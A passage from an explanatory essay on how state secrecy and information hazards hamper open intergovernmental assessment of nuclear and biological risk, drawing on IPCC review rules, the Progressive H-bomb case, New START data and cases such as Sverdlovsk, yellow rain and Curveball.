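# Classified information and information hazards in the open assessment of nuclear and biological risk

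## Open assessment and the two kinds of withheld information

An open scientific assessment is a review of existing research in which a reader can trace each conclusion to the evidence supporting it. Governments ask for one when a question is too big for a single study and too contested to leave to one country's experts. An assessment is intergovernmental if its experts work under a mandate from many governments. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

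Nuclear war and pandemics seem like obvious candidates for open assessment, and the United Nations has already created a panel to study the effects of nuclear war. But much of the evidence is withheld. Some of it is classified, which means that by law only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. Researchers and officials hold back other information because it could help anyone who obtained it kill a great many people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the risk of spreading such information an information hazard. The two kinds of withheld information look the same from outside, but they call for different responses. An assessor who confuses them may press a government to release something nobody should release, or accept a refusal that should have been challenged.

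### How the IPCC handles evidence

The IPCC's authors assess the quality of other people's research (IPCC, 2024). The IPCC runs no climate models and takes no measurements itself. Its Sixth Assessment Report cites more than 66,000 sources, with full citations at the end of each chapter so that readers can look up the originals.

The written procedures go back to 1999. The Panel revised them heavily in 2011, after press scrutiny of errors in its Fourth Assessment Report led to an independent review. A chronology in IPCC (2026) lists smaller changes in 2012 and 2013. In March 2026, delegates discussed revising the procedures again but left the question for future sessions, according to the IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* (2026), so the 2013 text still governs how authors treat a source.

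Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), authors should give priority to peer-reviewed literature. They may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutes if they check the quality themselves. Newspapers, blogs and personal communications of scientific results are generally not acceptable sources.

The IPCC accepts unpublished sources that the public can't easily get, as long as its reviewers can get them. An author who wants to use a document that is not publicly or commercially available must send the full reference and a copy to the Technical Support Unit, the office that serves the author's working group. The working group's co-chairs then give the document to any reviewer who asks for it during the review. After the report is published, the IPCC's Secretariat stores the document so that it can be consulted if somebody later alleges an error.

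Suppose a panel with the same rules wanted to say how often warning systems have falsely reported a missile attack. One of its authors, a retired officer, has read the logs. She can't send a copy to the support unit without breaking the law. She also can't write that a well-informed person thinks the number is low, because the rules don't allow personal communications as sources. What she knows stays out of the chapter, and her co-authors may not learn that anything was left out.

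Review makes the problem of withheld information worse. An IPCC draft goes through two rounds of review, first by experts (normally for eight weeks) and then by governments and experts together. The IPCC seeks as many reviewers as possible, from both rich and poor countries. This helps catch mistakes, but evidence shared so widely can't be kept secret. If a panel showed the evidence only to reviewers with the right clearance, a reviewer in Washington and one in Nairobi would in effect be judging different chapters. The IPCC also appoints two to four review editors per chapter to check that authors have properly considered each substantive comment. A review editor can't check this when an author's only answer is that the reviewer would agree if he could see the withheld evidence.

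Once the IPCC has accepted a report, it posts the reviewed drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website. Comments are not anonymous. The IPCC told reviewers of its special report on climate change and land that their names, affiliations and countries of residence would appear in the published volume. Publishing these records lets outsiders evaluate the review process, which they could not do if it were closed. *Enhancing the review process in global environmental assessments*, a journal article, used the files from the Fourth and Fifth Assessments to do this. It found the process fit for purpose on the whole but listed outstanding issues, the first being that the overwhelming majority of reviewers came from developed countries.

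Governments endorse the reports at the end, in two ways. They "accept" the long chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through them sentence by sentence. The Summary for Policymakers, the short version that ministers may read, needs "approval", which delegates give line by line. Approval means that the summary is consistent with the chapters. According to the news report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), it is also a large part of why the governments of the body's 195 member states take the reports seriously.

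With secret evidence, most delegates in the line-by-line session would have to approve a sentence whose basis they have never seen. A delegate from a nuclear-armed state could object that the sentence is wrong and decline to say why, and the others could not tell whether the delegate knew something or was bluffing. Agreement is hard enough when all the literature is public. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 governments failed, at the sixth attempt since 2024, to settle when the next three climate reports should appear, and the chair suspended the session. That dispute was about dates and not findings, so it is a discouraging sign but only weak evidence of how the same governments would treat a sentence about their own arsenals.

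### Securitized hazards and risk pathways

A securitized hazard is one that states handle as a matter of national security, withholding much of the evidence on it. Gaps in the public evidence on nuclear and biological risk often exist because someone collected the data and then kept it secret, whereas gaps in climate science mostly reflect a lack of measurements.

Scale alone doesn't make a hazard securitized. An asteroid could do as much damage as a war, but *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) found that the groups who track asteroids strongly emphasise openness and shared data. By contrast, the treaty that bans biological weapons has no verification regime (attempts to negotiate one failed in the early 2000s) and, by the paper's count, a support unit of three people. The body that oversees the chemical weapons ban has around 500 staff and a system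 of inspections. Assessors of biological weapons risk therefore lack evidence, because no neutral body collects facts that a chapter could cite.

The assessor needs the evidence to trace a risk pathway, the sequence of steps by which a hazard could lead to a catastrophe. Rhodes and Kemp define existential risk as any risk with "plausible pathways" to human extinction or to a drastic and permanent curtailment of progress. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the UN's disaster risk office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) argue that definitions of catastrophe often focus on the end state and that the process of escalation gets too little attention. They divide the process into hazard (what may do harm), exposure (who and what it could harm) and vulnerability (whatever makes them easier to harm).

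One example is a nuclear war that blocks sunlight and so disrupts food production around the world. The later steps of that pathway are open science, because people who model the atmosphere and crops publish their work. The earlier steps, such as how the war starts and what the warheads hit, depend on plans that military staffs keep secret. When a pathway mixes public and secret steps like this, an open panel may be well informed about the later steps but have to guess at the earlier ones.

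### Secrecy for one state, and secrecy for everyone

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets American rules for classifying information. In it, President Obama justified secrecy as serving the interests of one country by protecting its citizens, democratic institutions, homeland security and dealings with foreign nations.

An official could classify information under the White House order only if four conditions held:

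- the official had the authority to classify;
- the US government owned the information, produced it, had it produced or controlled it;
- the information fell into one of the order's listed categories;
- the official had reasonable grounds to expect that a leak would damage national security, and could identify or describe the damage.

If there was significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official was not to classify at all.

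According to The IT Law Wiki, a person generally has to show eligibility to the agency concerned, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know before seeing classified information. A clearance is a government's formal judgment that a person is eligible because it can trust them with secrets. Need to know means that the person's work requires the particular information, so even an officer with the highest clearance has no right to look through files their work doesn't require. Each government makes these decisions about its own files, and other governments have no obligation to honour them, which creates a difficulty for a panel that answers to nearly all governments.

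Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The hazard depends on what a reader could do with the information, not on whether a government owns it, so a fact from a university is exactly as hazardous as the same fact from a weapons laboratory. Bostrom's typology covers much more than weapons (the outline of it on the Alignment Forum, *Information Hazards*, includes spoilers and embarrassment), but the relevant part for nuclear and biological risk is information that helps someone cause mass harm.

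A government might classify the number of warheads its country owns because a rival could use that number to plan better. But knowing the number wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so it is a state secret but not an information hazard in the narrow sense that matters here.

The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen can be the reverse case. *Types of information hazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that goes through Bostrom's definitions, gives it as an example of a "data hazard". If a privately funded laboratory worked out such a sequence, the US government would neither own nor control it, so it would not meet the second condition of the American test. An earlier order, the White House's *Classifications of National Security Information* (1982), also barred officials from classifying basic research that was not clearly related to national security. There are good reasons to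 keep the secrecy system away from ordinary science, but doing so can leave dangerous biology entirely outside that system, with the decision to publish resting mostly with researchers, funders and journal editors.

A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, which appears in the same post, is both classified information and an information hazard. If it leaks, the state that drew it up loses an advantage and everyone else is less safe.

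Some information is also kept secret for no good reason. A hypothetical example is a memo recording that a government laboratory ignored a faulty seal for two years before replacing it, which would be of no use to an enemy or a terrorist. The White House order of 1982, since replaced, forbade officials to classify information in order to conceal administrative error or spare an agency embarrassment. The rule implies that the temptation is real, though it is not evidence of how often officials give in. Such material is valuable to risk assessors because they need records of laboratory accidents to estimate how often they happen, and those records are usually embarrassing.

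### Who can lift each barrier

A government can publish its warhead count whenever it decides the number no longer needs protecting. It bears most of the harm from disclosure itself, and it can weigh that harm against the benefit of being believed. An assessor who encounters a classified figure can therefore negotiate with the government, arguing that the figure is old, that rivals have probably guessed it, or that a range would be enough.

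The owner's consent isn't enough to justify releasing an information hazard. If the laboratory with the pathogen sequence decides to publish, the people who might suffer from its misuse live all over the world, and nobody has asked them. They also can't undo the decision afterwards. Similarly, the owner of the thermonuclear blueprint might conclude that the design is obsolete for its own forces and could lawfully release it, but the design would still be valuable to a state or group that has none.

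The two kinds of withheld information are harder to separate than this suggests. A state that reveals a weakness in its own defences might tempt a rival to strike, and the fallout would cross borders, so declassifying can hurt third parties too. Withholding hazardous information can also do harm if the people designing vaccines or safeguards needed it. And a government that withholds a dangerous finding on behalf of humanity conveniently keeps the finding itself. An outsider usually can't tell which motive is at work, because requests for the warhead count, the blueprint and the memo about the seal can all be refused in the same way. Under the American test, an official had to be able to describe the damage a leak would cause, but none of the four conditions required describing it to the public.

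A panel with the IPCC's rules would never include classified evidence, but it may easily include hazardous information, since authors can assemble it from open papers without asking anyone. If a reviewer objected that a paragraph would be too useful to an attacker, and the authors agreed and cut it, the rules would still require the panel to post the earlier draft on its website after the report was accepted, along with the reviewer's signed comment explaining why the paragraph is dangerous.

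## Why states keep nuclear weapons information secret

Nuclear-armed states hide bomb designs, warhead counts and accident reports for different reasons, and some of those reasons leave a panel more room to negotiate than others.

### What governments hide

Governments keep weapon designs secret mainly to slow proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. A country building its first bomb can lose years on approaches that don't work, and a good description of a working design would help it avoid that delay. Nearly everyone benefits from this secrecy, including people in countries without nuclear weapons. It also does little to hinder a risk panel, because modellers estimating the effects of a war need to know how many warheads would explode, how powerful they would be and where they would land, but not how they are built.

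States keep details of their nuclear stockpiles secret so that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to retaliate, since the ability to retaliate is what deters an attack. A rival who knew where every warhead was could try to destroy them all at once. The total number is less sensitive than the locations, at least for a state with thousands of warheads. But if a state has only 40, a rival who learns the number can calculate how many it would have to destroy before the retaliation would be tolerable. A small arsenal may also deter better if others think it is bigger.

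An enemy who saw a war plan would know what to move, harden or defend, and might learn which threats are bluffs. Many governments also stay vague about what would make them use nuclear weapons, so that the threat covers more situations. Secrecy about targets makes the consequences of a nuclear war harder for an assessor to estimate, because a strike on missile silos in empty country would have very different effects from a strike on cities.

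Alert and command procedures determine who can order a launch, how crews check that an order is real and how fast they can act on it. A saboteur could use the details to forge or block an order, and a rival could use them to work out how quickly it would have to strike first. Some general information about alert levels is public. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that estimates the world's nuclear arsenals each year, reported in its press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that states kept between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles in January 2026, nearly all Russian or American. A panel studying accidental war could cite that number but still would not know how many minutes a crew has or how often the warning systems are wrong.

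Secrecy about accidents is the hardest kind for outsiders to judge. A report on a damaged bomb may reveal a design feature or a storage site, but it may also reveal carelessness, and the people who decide whether to release it often belong to the organisation that had the accident. Governments have disclosed some near misses decades later, which helps historians more than it helps anyone assessing current forces.

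### Secret from the start

Under the executive order on classification, information becomes secret when an official decides that it should. American law on nuclear weapons works the other way round. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in 1946 and carried it over into the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The category covers "all data concerning" three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
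- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

US law treats all nuclear weapons data as Restricted Data, a category of secret information, unless the government has declassified it or otherwise removed it from the category. Lawyers therefore describe nuclear weapons data as "born classified". According to *Restricted Data*, an online encyclopedia article, the definition is usually interpreted to cover even information that no US agency helped create. On that reading, a physicist who worked out a new weapon design at home from textbooks would have produced a government secret. The definition has hardly changed since 1946, when the United States was the only country that had exploded a nuclear weapon.

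In the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, whose role the Department of Energy now fills, to decide from time to time which data it could publish "without undue risk" to defence and security, and to keep the category under continuous review. The executive order settles doubtful cases in favour of openness, but weapons data stays secret by default until the Department reviews it and decides it can be published.

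### The Progressive case

The government has tested this power against a publisher once. In February 1979 a freelance writer, Howard Morland, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The managing editor sent the Department of Energy a copy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

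In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren stopped publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop the bomb faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of capable scientists. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb at the time, about 26 years after the first American one, and Warren took this as a sign that the knowledge was not easy to get.

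He then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom, but a later court could correct him, whereas wrongly ruling against the government might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could correct. This serious argument applies to many information hazards. Taken alone, though, it would justify banning almost anything with a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so it mattered a lot whether the article added to what other countries could find out.

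The experts disagreed about whether the manuscript's design ideas were available from public sources. Hans Bethe, a physicist who helped build the first atomic bombs, swore for the government that the public literature did not contain them. According to *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's own record of the case, experts on the other side thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work them out from public documents. Warren sided with Bethe.

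In June the magazine came back with awkward news. Two government reports on weapons had sat on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of the reports contained the three concepts that the government had called the essential secret of the bomb. In Warren's second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he kept the ban in place anyway. He held that a mistaken release did not put the reports in the public domain, as far as the law was concerned, and he admitted that he couldn't tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read them. So the information was legally secret, but nobody knew whether it was secret in fact. An assessor of information hazards would care mostly about the second question. (Congress later ordered the Department of Energy to report inadvertent releases of Restricted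 Data every quarter, under a provision in the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*.)

The case ended without a clear winner. Other newspapers published the secret, the government dropped its suit, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, by the count in *The H-Bomb Case*. No appeals court ruled on whether "born classified" is constitutional when used against people who never held a clearance.

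The government claimed that it could censor information from public sources if somebody combined it into something dangerous. This matters for open assessments because they combine public information. On this theory, an American author who combined open papers on weapon design could produce Restricted Data without ever seeing a classified page. But Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details of the bomb to debate nuclear policy, and it is hard to see why a panel on nuclear risk would need to include them either.

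The Federation of American Scientists, founded by scientists who had built the first bombs, told Warren that a courtroom was a poor place to settle such conflicts. It also warned that recombinant DNA, then a new technology, might one day raise the same problem. At its suggestion, Warren offered the two sides a panel of five mediators with security clearances: two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. At least one side must have refused, because he issued the injunction that day.

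### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids

International law would also constrain a panel. In Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. They also promise not to assist, encourage or induce any non-nuclear-weapon state, in any way, to make or acquire them. The article doesn't mention information, but giving such a state a working design would very likely count as assistance.

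Most members of an intergovernmental panel would come from countries without nuclear weapons. If France showed the panel how a warhead's safety features work, to help it estimate the chance of an accidental detonation, members from Brazil and Indonesia would see the drawings. France could check their backgrounds and have them sign nondisclosure agreements, but that would only address the risk of carelessness or dishonesty. France has also promised not to help countries without nuclear weapons acquire them, and that promise applies however trustworthy the members are. American officials would also have to consider the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will give an advantage to any foreign nation.

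Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers less information than a cautious official might claim. A warhead count or a record of how often France's warning systems have raised false alarms is no help to a bomb-builder. If a government cites the treaty to withhold such facts, a panel can reasonably ask how they would help someone build a bomb. Article I also does not bind India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined the treaty, though they have their own reasons to keep their designs secret.

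### Warhead totals, released and withheld

The United States has alternately published and classified its warhead total for thirty years, mostly depending on who was in office. The latest figure in the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) is 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. About 2,000 more were retired and awaiting dismantlement. The department said it published the figures because openness about stockpiles is important for nonproliferation and disarmament, including commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

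In December 1993, the United States released the size of its nuclear stockpile for the years before 1962. The Obama administration released the figures for later years in 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home*. Updates followed until the first Trump administration stopped them for three years. The Biden administration resumed them in October 2021 but stopped in 2022. At a treaty conference that August, observers expected Secretary of State Antony Blinken to announce the new total, but he gave only a rough percentage reduction since 1967. The Federation suspected that the administration withheld the number because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

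In 2023 the Defense and Energy departments twice refused requests from the Federation of American Scientists for newer nuclear weapons figures. The second refusal came on the day an American ambassador had to repeat data from 2020 at a special session on nuclear transparency in Geneva. The Federation then wrote to President Biden to ask for the figures (Federation of American Scientists, 2024), and the government published them in July 2024.

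The released figures show only two annual increases in the US nuclear stockpile since 1996, both in periods that the government at first kept secret. After the 2021 release, the Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* reported that the stockpile had grown by 20 warheads between September 2018 and September 2019, perhaps because of a new low-yield warhead. The 2024 release shows a rise of 55 warheads between 2021 and 2022. Secrecy delayed public knowledge of changes that someone watching for a new arms race would have wanted to see. Two cases don't prove a motive, however, and the government also withheld figures for years in which the stockpile shrank.

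Other governments publish less. Britain had also recently cut back what it discloses, and in 2023 the Federation counted four of the nine nuclear-armed states as becoming less open. The TPNW Scientific Advisory Group advises the members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its *Update to the 2023 report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2025) found no significant update on arsenal size in the past year from any state except the United States. Israel releases nothing and censors public discussion of the subject at home. In Truthout's *As Tensions Rise Globally, Experts Call for More Nuclear Transparency*, Hans Kristensen, who leads much of the work on outside estimates, called North Korea "propaganda transparent", meaning it boasts about its weapons to get attention. He thought China had become somewhat less secretive as its arsenal grew.

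### The loss of New START data

For Russia, the best official numbers came from a treaty with the United States. New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, according to *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, a factsheet from the Russian state news agency TASS. The two governments exchanged data and inspected each other's bases, and the State Department published totals twice a year. One release, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, listed 1,585 deployed warheads for the United States and 1,512 for Russia, and included details as specific as the 11 deployed American B-2 bombers. The treaty didn't count warheads in storage, so the public still had an incomplete picture. But a panel assessing nuclear risk could have cited these figures much as a climate panel cites a temperature record.

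Russia and the United States stopped sharing data under the New START treaty in stages. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to inspectors, saying that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. According to the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group, the last totals based on exchanged data are from 1 September 2022. The United States published its own totals for March 2023, but neither side published any in 2024, the first year without them since the treaty began. The American government still released the size of its overall stockpile that summer, while the Russian government released nothing to replace the missing data.

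New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year, but *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) notes that he said nothing about restoring verification. Both countries could therefore have kept to the limits without giving assessors any new numbers. President Trump turned the offer down and said he wanted a better treaty. Thomas DiNanno, one of his officials, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense given China's build-up (quoted in Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded the week the treaty expired, mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

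The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement did not lay out steps towards limiting arsenals or managing the risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The promise is welcome, and data may follow, but it does not replace a treaty that obliged two of the three countries to count their weapons and show each other the results. In the meantime, outside estimates matter more. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimated in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) that the American stockpile held about 3,700 warheads in February 2026.

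### Is too much of it secret?

Most critics of nuclear secrecy accept that some of it is justified. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* accepts that some nuclear secrets are legitimate and disputes only the secrecy of stockpile totals. These critics object to over-classification, which means keeping information secret when its release would do little or no harm.

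In 1997, a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan made the best-known official complaint about excessive secrecy. It argued that the American government kept far too many secrets, and that this made the important ones harder to protect because people stop respecting a classification stamp they see on everything. It also thought that secrecy led to worse policy by keeping facts from people who could have corrected mistakes. Alex Wellerstein showed in his 2021 history of American nuclear secrecy that scientists and officials argued over what to hide from the beginning. Today's boundaries may therefore partly reflect who won those arguments, and a panel needn't treat them as a neutral measure of danger.

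Defenders of secrecy reply that rivals don't reciprocate openness. When the American government published its warhead total, a writer for The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, doubted that Russia or China would follow, and the evidence so far supports that prediction. But their failure to follow is little evidence that disclosure harmed the United States. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, thinks the idea of harm is "nonsensical". In Progressive Hub's *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security, says analyst Matt Korda*, he argues that the United States either has a force that can survive an attack and retaliate or it doesn't, and that publishing the total doesn't change this. His argument seems right for a country with thousands of warheads, some of them on submarines that are hard to find, but it is much less convincing for the country with 40.

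A better defence of secrecy is that facts can reveal more together than they do separately. A total that looks harmless might give a rival the last piece of information it needs to work out a secret, and only somebody who knows all the related information can tell. Officials can also release a number later if they withhold it now, but they can't take it back once it is released, as the episode at the Los Alamos library shows. However, outsiders can't check whether a particular fact would help a rival in this way, and the officials who say it would have an incentive to withhold too much. They may lose their jobs if they release something harmful, but will probably never hear about it if they withhold something harmless.

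Critics of secrecy have the stronger case on the size of the US nuclear stockpile, since the government has now published the total for every year from 1945 to 2023 and says that doing so helps. They have almost no case on weapon design. War plans and alert procedures are harder to judge, because the public evidence doesn't show how much harm disclosure would do. A panel assessing nuclear risk would badly want both, and its best chance of getting them is probably to ask for old ones. The reason for hiding a target list from 1975 has weakened because most of the forces it was written for have been scrapped. Age doesn't weaken the reason for hiding weapon designs in the same way, since a hydrogen bomb built to a 1975 design would still work.

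## Why states withhold intelligence and biological data

A panel will usually find intelligence harder to obtain than old military records such as target lists, because intelligence can still do harm decades later. The name of an informant from 1975, for example, can get a family arrested. Intelligence also makes up much of the evidence on biological weapons, because a weapons programme can fit inside an ordinary-looking laboratory, with nothing to count in satellite images. Hospitals, universities and farm ministries hold much of the other evidence on biological risk, and their reasons for withholding it are often unrelated to defence.

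### Protecting sources and methods

Intelligence agencies talk about protecting "sources and methods", meaning the people who supply information and the techniques for collecting it. Publishing an otherwise harmless fact can reveal how the agency learned it. If a government announces that a foreign laboratory ordered a certain machine on 3 May, and only four people knew about the order, the laboratory's security officers have four suspects. If the government publishes an intercepted phone call, the callers will change phones.

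Allied agencies also share what they collect, usually on the understanding that the recipient won't pass it on without permission. A government that wants to help a panel may therefore need consent from an ally that would rather not share the information.

An assessor needs to know the source of a claim to judge it. A report that a laboratory is making anthrax is much more credible from a technician with photographs than from a defector who heard it secondhand and wants a visa. American agencies label their judgments as low, moderate or high confidence to show how good the analysts think their evidence is, but readers can't check either the label or the claim without the sources. The IPCC lets its authors use a government report if they check its quality themselves, which they couldn't do with a report that withheld its sources.

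### Biodefence, accidents and outbreaks

Biodefence means protecting people against biological attack. A government that does it well looks for its own weaknesses, such as vaccine shortages. Officials need a list of those weaknesses to decide what to fix, but an attacker could use it to choose what to exploit. The US government keeps parts of its bioterrorism risk models secret for much the same reason. Some of these findings are information hazards as well as state secrets, because a weakness that one country finds in itself probably exists in poorer countries too.

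Secrecy about biodefence makes it harder for other countries to tell whether a state is complying with the Biological Weapons Convention. The 1972 treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but lets members keep dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes. Defensive research can look a lot like offensive research from outside, especially when a guarded laboratory publishes nothing.

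Laboratory accidents seldom involve military secrets. A university that reports an accident risks being sued and losing its grants and its permission to work with the microbe, and the employee who speaks up may lose their job. When the state owns the laboratory, it can easily hide these motives by classifying the accident on national security grounds.

Governments hold back outbreak data because disclosing an outbreak can damage their economies. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Other health ministries will have seen that prompt reporting can lead to travel bans. If an outbreak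 might have begun on a badly regulated farm or in a laboratory, the government also faces blame and possibly demands for compensation.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention gives an assessor little help because it has no verification system. Nobody checks the yearly declarations that members are supposed to exchange about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks. Negotiators spent the late 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The wish to keep biological secrets therefore helped prevent inspections that might have produced public evidence.

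A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaching it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia complained in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Two of the Council's fifteen members voted for an investigation, three voted against and ten abstained.

Talks on strengthening the treaty have resumed. In 2022 its members set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from Geneva, names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. During the August 2026 session, the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

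By the end of that session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure overstates their progress, because all of the agreement is provisional until the whole document passes, and easy paragraphs count as much as hard ones. On verification, delegates had nearly settled which subjects future discussions might cover, so even full agreement would give the treaty an agenda for discussing verification but would not provide for inspectors.

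The group scheduled its last session for 7–11 December 2026, leaving five working days for the remaining disputes. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) describes controls on exports of biological materials and technology as among the most contested issues. The group's recommendations go to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

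CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected that a military laboratory in the city had accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. If so, the Soviet Union was probably violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had joined four years earlier. The United States raised the matter publicly in March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference.

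Each side had evidence that the other couldn't examine. American agencies had satellite pictures and reports from emigrants. The Soviet government controlled access to the city and the survivors, and the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. In 1980 the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review its evidence. He was not convinced, and through the 1980s he thought the Soviet explanation, contaminated meat, was plausible. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to present that explanation in detail, and many of the scientists who heard them found it credible.

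The official account was discredited after the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said that the military had caused it. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies for more than a decade. In 1993 they and their colleagues published their findings on 42 victims. The damage was concentrated in the chest, which meant that the victims had inhaled the spores rather than eaten them.

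Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with survivors and the families of the dead, and the team used the answers, gravestones and an official list of victims to work out where people had been in the daytime. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994), the team showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility. Livestock had died of anthrax in several villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill.

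The independent scientist who had doubted the American government's account of the cause proved it correct without any of the government's secret evidence. He never got inside the military compound, and exactly what went wrong there is still not publicly known.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the American Secretary of State, announced that the Soviet Union's allies in Southeast Asia were using mould toxins as weapons. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people sick and killed some. Haig said the United States now had physical evidence. At first this was mostly a leaf and stem from Cambodia on which an American university laboratory had found the toxins.

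Sverdlovsk was a closed city, but anyone could collect the yellow spots on leaves that American officials attributed to an attack. Scientists in several countries examined the spots under a microscope and found pollen. American officials suggested that the attackers had mixed it in deliberately. Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley offered the simpler explanation that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. The pollen came from local plants and had lost its protein, as pollen does when bees digest it. In 1984 the two went to Thailand with colleagues, where a swarm of bees flying overhead covered them with yellow spots.

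*Yellow Rain: The Story Collapses* (1987), by Julian Perry Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, used released documents to show that the government's private evidence was weaker than its public statements. American and British government laboratories tested many more samples and could not confirm the toxins. An American team sent to Thailand to follow up the refugees' accounts found that many did not hold up on a second interview. Secrecy had kept the government's doubts from the public as well as protecting its informants.

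The United States never withdrew the charge, and some researchers still defend part of it. In a 2007 review of declassified material, Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer concluded that the evidence supported some kind of chemical or toxin attack on the Hmong. UN experts who investigated in 1982 could neither prove the allegation nor dismiss all of the evidence for it. The bee explanation accounts well for the yellow spots but not for every refugee's description of an attack, and it is too late to examine those people and places properly.

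### Iraq's mobile laboratories

On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological agents, mounted on trucks and railway cars. His main source was an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed to have supervised one. Powell said the man was hiding in another country and that Saddam Hussein would kill him if he found him, which is a strong reason for protecting a source.

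The engineer was making it up. He had arrived in Germany in 1999, and American military intelligence used the codename Curveball for him. The German foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him and passed on reports of what he said, but would not let American agencies interview him. So the American analysts who relied on him couldn't check his account either, and Powell, who was vouching for it to the world, was even further removed from him. Some CIA officers had doubts about Curveball before the speech. Powell also mentioned other sources, but the Pentagon's intelligence agency had judged one of them a fabricator in May 2002 and never recalled his report.

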